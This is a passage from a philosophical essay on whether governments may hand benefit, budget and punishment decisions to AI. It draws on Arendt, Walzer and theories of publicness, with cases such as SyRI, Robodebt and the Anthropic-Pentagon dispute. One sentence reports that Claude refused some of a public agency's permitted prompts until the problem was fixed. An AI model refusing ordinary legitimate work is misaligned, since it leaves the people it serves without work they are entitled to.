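By Herzog's criteria, a machine could handle much of the benefit decision. The law fixes an income limit, and comparing bank deposits with declared income is the kind of repetitive task she would hand over. Deposits that fit no category are harder. In *Against Digital Worldlessness*, Ziarek draws on Arendt to contrast the correlations that software finds in large data sets with stories, which have actors and events and are attempts to make sense of why things happened. A program might flag two transfers as suspicious, while the family could explain that a cousin lent them money for a boiler in January and they repaid it in March.

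Still, the next version of the program could have a box for loans, or could read the family's letter. If it then decided as accurately as a good official, Arendt's account would give only weak support for having the official decide. The family and the official were not deciding anything together, and they did not meet as equals, since the official could stop the family's rent money.

Her account gives better support for human discussion of the rules that the program applies. People disagree about how much suspicion justifies stopping a payment, and those who have lived on benefits see the question differently from those who audit them. But Ziarek warns that stories can also legitimize domination. A minister's story about one spectacular fraud may harm families more than any statistic, so it matters who gets to reply to it.

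The budget meets all of Herzog's criteria for a decision people should keep. Citizens dispute its goals, and a good budget may require ending a program that has run for forty years. Even if a machine's budget were just as good, citizens would lose the chance to argue, change minds and start something nobody had planned, which is what politics consists of for Arendt.

Real parliaments may provide little of this. Party leaders usually know the result of a budget vote in advance, and members speak to empty seats. Herzog concedes that Arendt's idea of politics does not match the institutions of representative democracy. A defender can answer that members sometimes rebel and that voters can vote them all out, so the possibility of action remains even in years when neither happens. But people seldom use that possibility, and a large enough improvement in hospital care might seem worth losing it.

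### Was routine administration ever action?

A critic can go further and argue that nothing is lost when machines take over routine administration, because it was never action in Arendt's sense. She wrote that the Greek realm of human affairs excluded everything "merely necessary or useful", and paying benefits on time is both necessary and useful.

Herzog replies that Arendt's categories need not correspond to separate places. Several of Arendt's readers have argued that people can judge and begin something new wherever they meet, even inside a hierarchy. Car factories, for example, had canteens and union meetings. Studies of supermarket cashiers found that they valued their job for more than the money. Managers have also never been able to control complicated work completely, so they have had to leave employees some freedom to organize it. Colleagues who use that freedom may start to question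 the goals as well as the methods. Herzog imagines a team of caseworkers who meet every morning to share out tasks and discuss difficult cases. If software allocates the cases, the team no longer holds that meeting, and the caseworkers lose a chance to say that the office has been pursuing the wrong people.

Arendt's text gives this reading some support. She found an element of action in every activity. She also held that people reveal who they are even when they talk about purely practical matters, and that one word can sometimes change everything. So the critic is wrong to say that nothing is lost.

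But the reply changes what the argument protects. The caseworkers' meeting is valuable because of what happens among the caseworkers, and the family whose payment they discuss is not in the room. The office could let the software decide and still meet each morning to argue about its results. It might even have more time for this, and Herzog accepts that algorithms could free people for such practices. Her extension of Arendt is a good reason to preserve discussion at work, but it does not show that a person must make each benefit decision.

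### Action is not control

Arendt also did not think people control human affairs, which is a more awkward problem. In her account, everyone who acts also has to suffer what others do in response, and the consequences have no natural limit. The craftsman, by contrast, controls his result from beginning to end, and she blamed philosophers for wanting politics to work the same way. She therefore seems to be the wrong author to quote in defense of human control. Her argument supports human action, which may well turn out badly.

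The objection is right about control over outcomes. If that were the aim, a reliable machine might serve it better than any assembly, and Arendt would count this against the machine's admirers. But she also praised moderation, and thought laws mattered so much because action has no limits of its own. She found two remedies within action. People can make promises, which give them some security in an uncertain future, and they can forgive, which lets them begin again after an act that nobody can undo. Herzog observes that an algorithm "going wild" can be as unpredictable as human action without having either remedy. A ministry can still promise to withdraw a faulty program and ask the families for forgiveness, but only through its people.

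Arendt also left room for another kind of control, over whether to use a technology at all. Writing about nuclear weapons and attempts to create life in the test tube, she said that science could not settle whether to use such knowledge. She called this a political question "of the first order" and did not want to leave it to professional scientists or professional politicians. On that view, citizens should decide whether software may stop people's benefits, even though they cannot foresee everything that will follow or control the results. They would have a say in what they were starting and could meet again to start something else.

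### Could a machine be one of the equals?

Nothing so far shows that only humans can act. Dewandre's redrawn distinction between public and private allows for non-human agents, provided that they treat others as equals and need their recognition. She counts the member states of the European Union as agents when they deal with one another in this way. An artefact, by contrast, is anything people treat only as a means to some function, and Dewandre points out that humans can be treated this way too. If a state can be an agent, it would be hard to exclude a machine merely because it is not human.

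Present systems do not easily qualify as agents on these terms. Their owners run them to perform functions, and a system that escapes its owners' control does not become an agent by doing so. Dewandre would class it with nature, as something agents have to cope with. She also describes those who need plurality as beings who can have enough of something, and complains that companies always want more. That description is hard to reconcile with her acceptance of organizations as agents. It would also exclude a program built to maximize a score, though not every machine that someone might build.

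Arendt gives a reason for doubt that Dewandre does not use. She wrote that action would be an unnecessary luxury if people were "endlessly reproducible repetitions of the same model". Humans cannot be reproduced this way, but anyone with the file can copy software. A thousand copies of one program in a parliament would add only one point of view. However, copies might come to differ if they had different experiences, as identical twins do. Arendt cannot reply that humans have a special essence, because she doubted that we could ever know whether we have one. Her link between beginning and birth is suggestive, but she does not show that only beings that were born can begin something new.

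If a machine did qualify as a political actor, it would join the others as an equal and could put its view of the budget to them. It would have no right to write the budget alone, because plurality rules out any sole maker, even a human finance minister who knows best.

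## Keeping government, business and home apart

Arendt's equals can refuse to let anyone write the budget alone, but people also gain power over public decisions without asking anyone for it. For example, a rich man pays for a party's campaign, or a company becomes the only one that knows how to run the benefits system. The American philosopher Michael Walzer built a theory of justice around such cases in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that a society can live with a good deal of inequality, as long as people who succeed in one area of life can't use that success to take over the others.

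### What success should not buy

Walzer thinks different goods should be distributed by different rules. Medical care should go to people who are ill, public service jobs to qualified candidates, and political power to those who can persuade their fellow citizens. He calls the area in which a good and its rule apply a sphere.

1. What a good means to the people who share it determines how they should distribute it.
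2. Different goods have different meanings, so having one of them is not in itself a reason to receive another.
3. Someone who can convert one good into all the others dominates the people who lack it.
4. A just society therefore prevents such conversions, even when the person came by the first good honestly.

A shopkeeper can justly become much richer than her neighbors and buy a yacht, but it is unjust if her money also gets her a faster operation or a more lenient judge. If society prevents this, different people will do best in different spheres of life, which Walzer calls complex equality.

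Walzer uses the term "blocked exchanges" for things that money may not buy, such as votes, verdicts and release from military service. During the American Civil War, a law of 1863 let a drafted man stay at home if he paid $300, about a year's pay for a laborer. Riots followed in New York. In Walzer's view, the wrong lay in putting a price on a duty that citizens owed equally, not in the fact that some men had $300. Congress ended the fee for most men in 1864, but they could still pay substitutes to serve in their place.

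People also try to convert skill into power. Plato compared the city to a ship that needs a trained pilot. Walzer answers that the passengers choose where to go and how much danger to accept before they need a pilot. Like Aristotle, he denies that skill gives anyone the authority to rule. This argument is intrinsic, but it is less convincing against a machine that also has good judgment about ends, because Walzer's pilot only knows how to sail.

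### Technology firms and public tasks

The philosopher Tamar Sharon applied Walzer's theory to the Covid-19 pandemic in *Blind-Sided by Privacy?* (2021). In 2020 Apple and Google jointly built software that let phones record nearby phones, so that health authorities could warn people who had been close to someone infected. The companies kept these records on people's own phones. Almost every smartphone runs on one of their operating systems, so their design limited what governments could do. France wanted a central system and asked Apple to relax a restriction on Bluetooth, but Apple declined.

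Many privacy experts preferred the companies' design, but Sharon thought this approval distracted people from a different problem. *Public Actors Without Public Values* (Taylor, 2021) quotes her argument that the firms had converted an advantage they had fairly earned in digital goods into advantages in health and politics. In her view, epidemiologists should have had authority over the health questions, and politicians who answer to voters should have had authority over the political ones.

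Her complaint holds even if Apple and Google chose the better design. But it is hard to say what they should have done instead, because refusing to build anything would also have shaped every country's response. The damage arguably happened years earlier, when governments let two companies control nearly all phones.

Linnet Taylor describes how Cash Paymaster Services, which distributed South Africa's welfare grants electronically, used recipients' data to create a market for its sister companies. Those companies took payments for their products straight from people's welfare accounts. Challengers proved corrupt practices in court, but the firm kept its contract because the grants would otherwise have stopped. Recipients had formally consented to the firm's use of their data, but they could hardly refuse and still collect their money. Taylor calls this domination because the firm had far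 more power than the people who depended on it and could use that power arbitrarily.

Taylor proposes holding firms to public standards in proportion to how much they behave like states, rather than forcing every firm back into the market. A company that sorts citizens for a nationwide health measure would therefore owe the public more openness than one that sells shoes. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticizes her for conflating different standards for evaluating power. The criticism has some merit, since a firm might be open, careful and easy to sue, and still have no right to decide who gets a grant. Whether a private firm can ever act in citizens' name is a separate question, familiar from debates about privatization.

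### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

When a public office uses a company's AI model, it also takes on some of the company's choices. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. The incident later came up in a much larger dispute, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes.

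Anthropic's terms for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a firm from defense contracts over possible spying or sabotage.

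Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. He did not claim that his company should make military decisions, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. A manufacturer often knows best how its product fails, and it can ordinarily decline a sale. The restrictions were written terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not see directly how the department used Claude. Hegseth himself said the department had many other vendors to choose from, so Anthropic could not stop the government from doing anything a competitor's model could do.

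The opposing argument is close to Walzer's. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that officials accountable to the people should define the terms of war. The institute argued that a company that has become part of military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because building good models earns it money and customers but no authority over defense. If the few firms able to build the best models all adopted the same restriction, their lawyers would in effect be writing military policy.

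In an interview reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, also argued that weapons makers can't depend on software whose terms forbid weapons work. He listed battlefield management and weapons development among the forbidden uses, which is broader than the two restrictions in the court's account.

One can accept the case for elected control and still object to what the government did. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin held that the department was free to choose its vendors, but that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. A government acts as a customer when it buys elsewhere, but it uses political power to control what people may say and sell when it bars its contractors from any business with a critic, even business unrelated to the military.

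The government had also labeled Anthropic a risk under another statute, and on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair worry about using any such model in public decisions, but a poor reason to single out one vendor. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

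Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on November 18. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

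Whoever wins, the limits will rest on a company's contract or a ministry's reading of "lawful", not on a law that elected representatives have debated and passed. Congress could pass a law that bound every vendor and the department too. That law might also remain in force after some of Amodei's reasons for limits no longer applied. His doubts about autonomous warfare were practical and would lapse if the models became reliable, whereas his worry about surveillance would grow as they improved.

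### The state in the home

Governments also intrude on home life, often by combining records they already have. System Risk Indication, or SyRI, was a Dutch program for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labor fraud. The law let authorities link 17 categories of data from different public bodies, including records of work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, debts, benefits and health insurance. An agency replaced names with codes, and software compared the linked records with a risk model. The agency then restored the names of those who matched so inspectors could look at them more closely. Authorities used SyRI on whole neighborhoods, generally poor ones.

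On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life and the home. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that a government may use new technology for it, but they found that the law did not fairly balance this aim against the intrusion on privacy. The government would not reveal the risk model, partly because people might adapt their behavior to it, so outsiders could not check how it worked. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. The judges saw a danger that the software would link poverty or an immigrant background with fraud, and they found too little independent review of whether each project needed so much data. They declared the legislation not binding, and the government did not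 appeal. In 2024, the Dutch parliament passed a separate law on data-sharing partnerships, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

SyRI flagged people for officials to investigate but did not itself stop anyone's benefit, so a rule reserving benefit decisions for a person would not have affected it. Walzer's theory better explains what was wrong. A tenant gives the housing office her address so that she can rent a flat, and each of the other records had a similarly sensible purpose where officials first collected it. Linking the records turned ordinary dealings with a school or an insurer into evidence about her household.

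But the judges did not forbid all such crossings, and Walzer could hardly do so either. If welfare should go to people in need, the office that distributes it has to know something about their income and who lives with them.

### Choices that families hand over

People sometimes choose to involve AI in family decisions. A daughter who has to decide with her father where he will live might ask an AI agent to compare care homes, book visits and suggest a choice. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various everyday tasks they would want such an agent to do. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life. Each respondent judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area, which produced 2,601 answers on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

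| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Across all areas, people handed the whole task to the agent in 15.0 percent of answers and none of it in 16.0 percent. People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, while those who feared that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted it to do less. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, how far a task affected the well-being of people they cared about made no clear difference to how much they wanted the agent to do. That is a little worrying in the father's case, because the decision is about his well-being.

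Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming them. Yet respondents explicitly kept review, approval or the final say for a person in only 8.8 percent of the usable written answers. Many others asked for help or collaboration, which may or may not imply the same thing. Respondents who wanted no AI involvement did not get this question.

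The survey also provides little evidence about care decisions or government, since it included tasks such as tracking medication and checking a home for gas leaks, but none about where a relative should live and none about a public decision. All the respondents had used AI, nearly nine in ten considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and they were judging imagined situations. Their answers show that people distinguish between private tasks, but not that people would draw the same lines as Walzer.

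Popularity would not settle the matter. The father can let a machine choose his care home, just as he can let his daughter choose. If she lets the machine choose without asking him, she has given away a decision that was not hers, and a parliament that handed over the budget would face a similar complaint from voters. Delegation can also bring commercial interests into family decisions. If the agent recommends one chain of care homes because its maker earns a commission from that chain, the commission is influencing a decision that the family thought it was making out of love and duty.

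### Boundaries that keep moving

Walzer admits that spheres are conventions that depend on what people in a particular society think its goods are for, and those views change. For example, governments once sold public offices openly. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in a 1983 review that Americans disagree about whether medical care is something people may buy, so no shared meaning can determine the rule. Okin added that, where men have long held power, the "shared" understandings may be mostly theirs. Walzer even allowed that a caste society could be just by its own standards if its members truly accepted its beliefs, which many readers took as a reason to reject his theory.

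People may get used to machines making public decisions, which is a difficulty for Walzer's argument. If citizens came to see benefit payments as a technical service like street lighting, he would have little basis for telling them that they had misunderstood welfare.

A defender can reply that it matters how a boundary moves. The South African state found that it could not pay welfare grants without a payments company. Citizens had not debated the nature of welfare and concluded that the company should be able to market loans or insurance to grant recipients. Taylor borrows a related point from the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that no one will deal with a problem until a public cares about it. When a familiar app takes on a new public function, that public may never form. We can therefore accept that boundaries change and still object when they change through dependence or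 inattention. This preserves part of the original objection, but the defender is now asking citizens to argue about where the boundaries should go, much as Fraser did, and can no longer tell them where to draw them.

### Walls that hide private power

Separating business from government can also protect a business from the people it affects, because officials can treat public work as private business and deny the public its usual right to see the records. In 2019 the British government gave Amazon access to National Health Service material so that its Alexa devices could answer health questions. According to Taylor, the Department of Health withheld parts of the contract because publishing them might harm Amazon's commercial interests. When Frontex, the European Union's border agency, received a request about its big data and migration projects, it found 28 documents and refused to release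 27 of them, also on commercial grounds.

Walzer anticipated this use of his idea. In "Liberalism and the Art of Separation" (1984), he praised liberals for separating church from state and public office from family connections, but thought they had stopped too early, protecting the market from government while leaving owners free to govern their workers and buy political influence. *Spheres of Justice* gives the example of George Pullman, who built a town near Chicago for the workers at his railroad car factory and ran it as its landlord. Walzer held that owning the houses gave Pullman no right to govern the people in them, and in 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to give up the town. Confining business to its own sphere therefore takes active public control, and a state strong enough to exercise that control can easily build another system like SyRI.

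*The Digital Gorilla*, by Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), proposes checks and balances instead of separation. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises, and proposes institutions through which the four would limit one another. This has an advantage over separation, which can prevent one party from reading another's contracts and so from checking them. Calling an AI system a power in its own right is less helpful, even though Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say the term describes only how it functions and doesn't make it a person. In the Anthropic dispute, executives wrote the restrictions, officials imposed the penalties and judges reviewed them. Treating Claude as another party would only have made it harder to see who was responsible for what.

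Walls between the spheres and checks on business would not exclude a machine that a government built for itself. Suppose a parliament built its own model with public money, published everything about it and asked it to write the budget. No company would have bought influence, and no record would have left the home. Walzer could still object that political power belongs to those who persuade their fellow citizens, and that nobody had persuaded anyone. But that objection would rest on what citizens do when they govern, not on the separation of spheres.

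## Acting in the name of citizens

Even if a parliament's own model produced an excellent budget, a citizen might still feel that the budget wasn't hers. Last year's was worse, but in a sense she and her neighbors had passed it, through the members they elected. Some legal philosophers think she has a point. In their view, certain decisions are legitimate, meaning that whoever makes them has the right to bind other people, only when they are the citizens' own act, a property usually called publicness. These philosophers first developed the argument against private companies, with a prison as their main example.

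### The private prison

In 2004 Israel's parliament passed a law to create one prison run by a private corporation. The human rights division of a law college challenged the law in court, objecting that it transferred the power to imprison people to a business and fearing that the business would violate inmates' rights. The Supreme Court of Israel struck the law down in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), by a vote of eight to one according to JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court bans for-profit prisons* (2009).

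The concern about how inmates would fare is an instrumental argument, and a well-run private prison would answer it. According to *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh, 2026), the majority went further and held that the company's economic motive was enough to violate human rights, even if its guards treated inmates exactly as state guards would. Volokh, an American law professor who is skeptical of such arguments, replies that motive doesn't reliably distinguish private prisons from state ones, since former prison officials who care about the work may run a private prison and a state guard may care only about his pay.

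Medina makes a related complaint in *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*. In his reading, the judges relied on an untested prediction that the culture of profit-making organizations leads to abuse. Justice Levy, the only dissenter, wanted that prediction tested. According to the Supreme Court of Israel's summary of his opinion, he thought the state had merely exchanged its powers for powers of supervision, and that it was too early to say whether the prison would violate anyone's rights.

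Motive would also be a weak basis for objecting to machines. A program that a ministry owns has no shareholders to please.

### For us or in our name

In *The Case Against Privatization* (2013), Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argued that a state punishes to condemn a crime, and that only the state's own act can express its condemnation. In their view, a company's guard who locks a cell because the contract requires it conforms to the state's order but does not execute it on the state's behalf, so the punishment fails to express the condemnation that justified it. This argument does not depend on anyone's motives or on how inmates are treated. The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli objects that it will not persuade anyone who thinks prison is for reforming offenders or giving them what they deserve.

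Dorfman and Harel think the guard can't solve the problem just by resolving to see things as the state does, because the state's orders leave gaps and so give him no complete view to adopt. For example, a rule against disorderly conduct doesn't specify what to do about a prisoner who sings all night. As Volokh explains their theory, officials can fill such gaps in the citizens' name only on two conditions. They must work with other officials, in what Dorfman and Harel call a community of practice, to determine what the public interest requires. This practice must also be "integrative", meaning that elected politicians can step in at any time to guide or change it.

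Dorfman and Harel's later book, *Reclaiming the Public*, extends the idea to political authority in general. A boss makes decisions that affect us and a parent makes decisions for us, but a public institution is supposed to speak and act in our name. Its decisions must reflect the citizens' perspectives, or at least be consistent with them, and must be attributable to the citizens. Citizens then can't dismiss what their government does as somebody else's business, though this doesn't mean that each of them is to blame for it.

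They contrast this with two common defenses of public institutions, that they are more efficient than the alternatives and that they are more loyal to the general interest. Both defenses depend on comparisons in which a company or an AI system could come out ahead. Their own argument is intrinsic rather than comparative, and is meant to hold even under the equal-performance assumption.

Not every service has to be public in this strict sense. Dorfman and Harel argue that punishment and wars of self-defense do, but they don't say the same of trains or forests. In *Against Privatization as Such*, Dorfman and Harel (2015) still warn that privatizing one such service after another changes political life as a whole, because citizens share responsibility for less and less. Comparing public and private forestry one forest at a time would not reveal this cumulative effect.

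### Cordelli's four conditions

Cordelli's *The Privatized State* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from Kant. If one person could settle by her own judgment what others owe her, they would be subject to her will, and Kant thought this incompatible with their freedom. People therefore need a state, which can settle rights in everyone's name. Cordelli points out that the same problem arises inside the state, because laws leave a great deal to officials, and an official who fills the gaps with his own opinions rules over people just as a private person would.

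She therefore asks what it takes to act in somebody's name, and gives four conditions, which Volokh quotes in full. Applied to a benefits official, they come to this:

1. The citizens have validly given the official the power to stop payments.
2. The official stops the payment intentionally.
3. The official's reasons are not ones that the job rules out, such as a dislike of the father.
4. The case falls within the task, on a reasonable interpretation of what the citizens understood the task to be, or they approve the decision on review.

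Cordelli was writing about companies, but the second condition suggests an objection to software that Dorfman and Harel's theory doesn't contain. If a program has no intentions, it can't act in anyone's name, however well it performs. A defender of the program can reply that the intentions belong to the people who installed it, who intended payments to stop whenever the score passed a certain level. They had no intention about this particular family, but neither did the legislators who wrote the income limit. Like Weizenbaum's argument, the objection also depends on something machines lack, so it would no longer apply to machines that had intentions.

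### The argument against public algorithms

Harel made the argument about AI in a 2024 article with Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University. They mention punishment, parole and welfare payments among the decisions for which governments already use algorithms. The argument also appears in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, the seventh chapter of Harel's book with Dorfman, published the same year.

1. Some decisions get their legitimacy and value partly from who makes them, because they must be made in the citizens' name.
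2. A decision is made in the citizens' name only if it reflects their perspectives and can be attributed to them.
3. For that, the decision must be open to public discussion. Citizens must be able to see how it is made, take part in making it, and challenge it.
4. AI algorithms often fail these conditions or don't meet them well enough, and the cause is structural, so it will not disappear as the technology improves.
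5. A decision by an AI algorithm is therefore not a public decision, and this counts against using AI in place of officials.

Harel and Perl give a reason for reserving decisions to people, but other reasons can outweigh it. They ask governments only to take the loss of publicness into account, so a government could still decide that faster or more accurate payments are worth that loss.

The fourth premise combines two claims that are hard to reconcile. If algorithms only "often" fail, some must pass, so the fault can hardly lie in being an algorithm. The three conditions may differ here. Openness and challenge seem to depend on design, since an office can publish its program and hear appeals. Participation is harder to arrange. When officials argue over a difficult file, a colleague, a claimants' group or a minister can join in before they finish, but a trained model goes from the data to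 a score with no stage at which anyone could.

Openness may also create problems. Suppose the office tells the family that their payments would have continued if their deposits had been $200 lower. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The family learns how they might have got a different result, but not whether the state should care about $200. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that such explanations, and general transparency about a system, create new forms of dependence among experts, officials and the public, even though they are meant to empower individuals. Pamuk wants explanations that help the public scrutinize the power behind the system.

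### Frost on officials who talk to one another

Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, also starts from communities of practice, but looks at how administrations actually work. Nobody elects the staff of a benefits office, which makes their power suspect in a democracy. Frost argues that they can earn some legitimacy through how they deal with one another and with elected politicians. They debate, criticize, and draw on tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge that people use but can't write down. A caseworker may know, for instance, that a certain employer always pays its December wages in January. These practices let an administration follow the public's many conflicting views of its own interests, and so avoid dominating the people it serves.

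She claims that machine learning models rely on a different kind of knowledge and a different logic, so introducing them weakens such a community. She expects the damage to persist even if engineers remove bias and make the models easy to understand. Her word "impoverished" suggests that a decision can lose some of its publicness without losing all of it. This view fits an office where software does half the work better than a strict division into public and non-public decisions does.

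The point about tacit knowledge is weaker than the rest. Learned models are good at picking up patterns that nobody has written down, including late December wages. Under the equal-performance assumption, the model would get the family's case right, and Frost would have to rely on the value of the conversation itself. That is close to Herzog's argument about caseworkers' morning meetings, but Frost connects the meeting to the rest of the state, through which caseworkers can pass on what they learn to a minister and hear what the minister wants.

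### Reasons that connect a decision to the law

*Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, 2022) sets a less demanding standard, which doesn't require officials to share the citizens' perspective. It starts from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that people have an interest in being treated as equals and in being able to see that they are. On this account, an office that applies the law is legitimate if it serves the ends that the democratic lawmaker chose, bases each decision on reasons that connect the decision with those ends and with the facts of the case, and makes those reasons accessible.

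Their example is a speeding fine. The police may fine a driver because a device measured her car going too fast, but not because she drives a sports car and sports car drivers often speed, even if she was speeding. Machine learning tends to produce the second sort of reason, because it classifies people by their resemblance to earlier cases. It is also opaque. Nobody can read a rule off the numbers inside a trained network, researchers don't fully understand why these networks work as well as they do, and a vendor may keep the system secret.

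Some of this is out of date, because a language model can now write the family a letter giving reasons, which the risk-scoring software of 2022 did not do. But on this account the letter must give the actual reasons for the decision, and a model can write a persuasive letter even when the score was based on something else.

Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg end with a fairly permissive test. A public body may use machine learning, even if its workings remain obscure, as long as the institutions around it are public and give reasons. The decision to introduce the system must be open and reasoned, and the bodies that hear appeals must not use such systems. They also see no loss in automating steps that nobody explained before. For example, a police officer doesn't write an explanation when matching a driver to the photograph on her license, so none is needed when a camera does the matching.

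### The stopped benefit

Suppose a program stops the family's payments because of the two transfers from a cousin, and a good official would have done the same. On the 2022 account, whether the family has a complaint depends on the reason for the decision. "Your deposits exceeded the limit in January" links the family's conduct to a limit that parliament set. If the reason is instead that their account resembles those of people who committed fraud, that link is missing, and the family would have a complaint even if they had been hiding income. A tribunal with human members could correct this if the family appealed.

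Harel and Perl think the defect would remain even if the program gave the first kind of reason. The family could see the rule and contest the result, but no one would have taken part in deciding their case. The family would lose the ability to regard the decision as partly their own, though a family with no rent money may not miss that much. Other citizens lose more. When an official stops a payment in the citizens' name, a neighbor who thinks the decision cruel has a special reason to protest, because it was made on her behalf. If software stops the payment, and its actions aren't hers, her only reason to protest is that the decision was cruel.

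Volokh doubts that this difference matters. People already have sufficient reason to fight injustice wherever they find it, and he asks what a second reason would add. He also thinks it is an empirical question whether citizens feel more distant from decisions made outside government. They might watch a hated contractor far more closely than they watched a public prison. The same could happen with software, since newspapers seem more interested in algorithms that go wrong than in clerks who do.

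### Officials who work like machines

Harel and Perl refer readers to a critical article by Göran Duus-Otterström and Andrei Poama (2023). There are several objections to the argument that need no special knowledge of computers. One is that many officials already follow rules mechanically. The clerk looks up the income limit, compares it with the deposits and sends the letter. Harel and Perl themselves cite the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that an official takes pride in setting aside his own opinions to do what the job requires. By that standard, a program looks like the perfect official because it has no opinions to set aside.

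Dorfman and Harel can reply that acting in the citizens' name takes more than obedience. The clerk may notice that the limit produces absurd results for seasonal workers and mention it to a colleague, who knows that the minister has been asking about the same thing. Her routine decisions are part of a practice in which officials can reconsider the rules. But some clerks have no colleagues to ask and a quota to meet. On Dorfman and Harel's account, these clerks aren't acting in the citizens' name either, so replacing the program with one of them wouldn't solve the problem. Nor would it help much to have her approve the program's results. Perl, in *Beyond the Human in the Loop*, finds this kind of oversight inadequate for protecting fundamental rights and proposes an adapted form of due process instead.

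### A program adopted by statute

Parliament might also debate a program for a year and then enact it, including its threshold. If the citizens' representatives chose the program openly, its decisions would seem to be as much the citizens' act as anything a clerk does.

Dorfman and Harel considered the same reply in defense of contractors. They accepted that citizens answer for the original decision to privatize, but argued that this can't make up for the control citizens lose afterwards, because the contract bars them from changing course. Their argument is weaker against software. Parliament can change or withdraw a program the state owns without paying damages, because the program has no contractual rights as a company does.

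Dorfman and Harel accept that an election commission can be public even though politicians may not direct it, because the citizens judged that this arrangement would serve the general interest and can take the power back. Volokh argues that this exception could undo the rule, since a government may hire a contractor for the same reason. Dorfman and Harel answer that the contractor has a right against the citizens, while the commission has only a mandate from them. If that is the difference, a state-owned program belongs in the same category as the commission, because it has no right against the citizens.

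Cordelli has a better answer to the statute. She argues that a democratic people has no moral power to give away its own capacity to govern itself, even by a vote. Large-scale privatization does this gradually. Skilled staff leave for the private sector, officials who no longer do the work forget how to supervise it, and citizens lose interest in a government they no longer see. Automation could cause at least the second of these, which resembles the loss of skill that worried Yao. But Cordelli's argument concerns the total amount transferred, and each transfer may be harmless below some threshold, so it wouldn't stop parliament from automating child benefit if officials still ran most other things. The argument also depends partly on how automation affects a government, which makes it less purely intrinsic than it first appears.

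### Forms and formulas

If a program can't act in the citizens' name, perhaps a tax table can't either. Yet governments have used forms and formulas for centuries, and few people think that a decision stops being made in the citizens' name when it depends on an income limit.

The usual reply is that people write formulas and can read them. A member of parliament can ask why the limit is $2,000 and propose $2,200. With machine learning, the training process sets the millions of numbers that link a family's records to its score, and no member can propose an amendment to one of them. But if this reply justifies the tax table, it also justifies a good deal of software, including any program in which every rule comes from a statute, because such a program is a long formula run on a computer.

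However, a formula can be easy to understand and still lack public authority. Australia's Robodebt, which Frost names among the scandals that alarmed legal scholars, used only school arithmetic, but parliament had not authorized the method. The government averaged people's yearly income over fortnights and demanded money back from those whose benefit claims didn't match the average, including people who had earned most of their pay in a few months. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

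Juries pose a different problem for Dorfman and Harel's account, because jurors fail both of its conditions yet help decide who goes to prison. Volokh points out that jurors belong to no continuing practice, apply their own views of what is reasonable and must not take guidance from politicians. A defender could say that jurors are citizens and so don't need anyone to connect them with the citizens. That is plausible, but it makes publicness depend on who decides, and the two conditions were supposed to explain why that matters.

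### Finding out what citizens think

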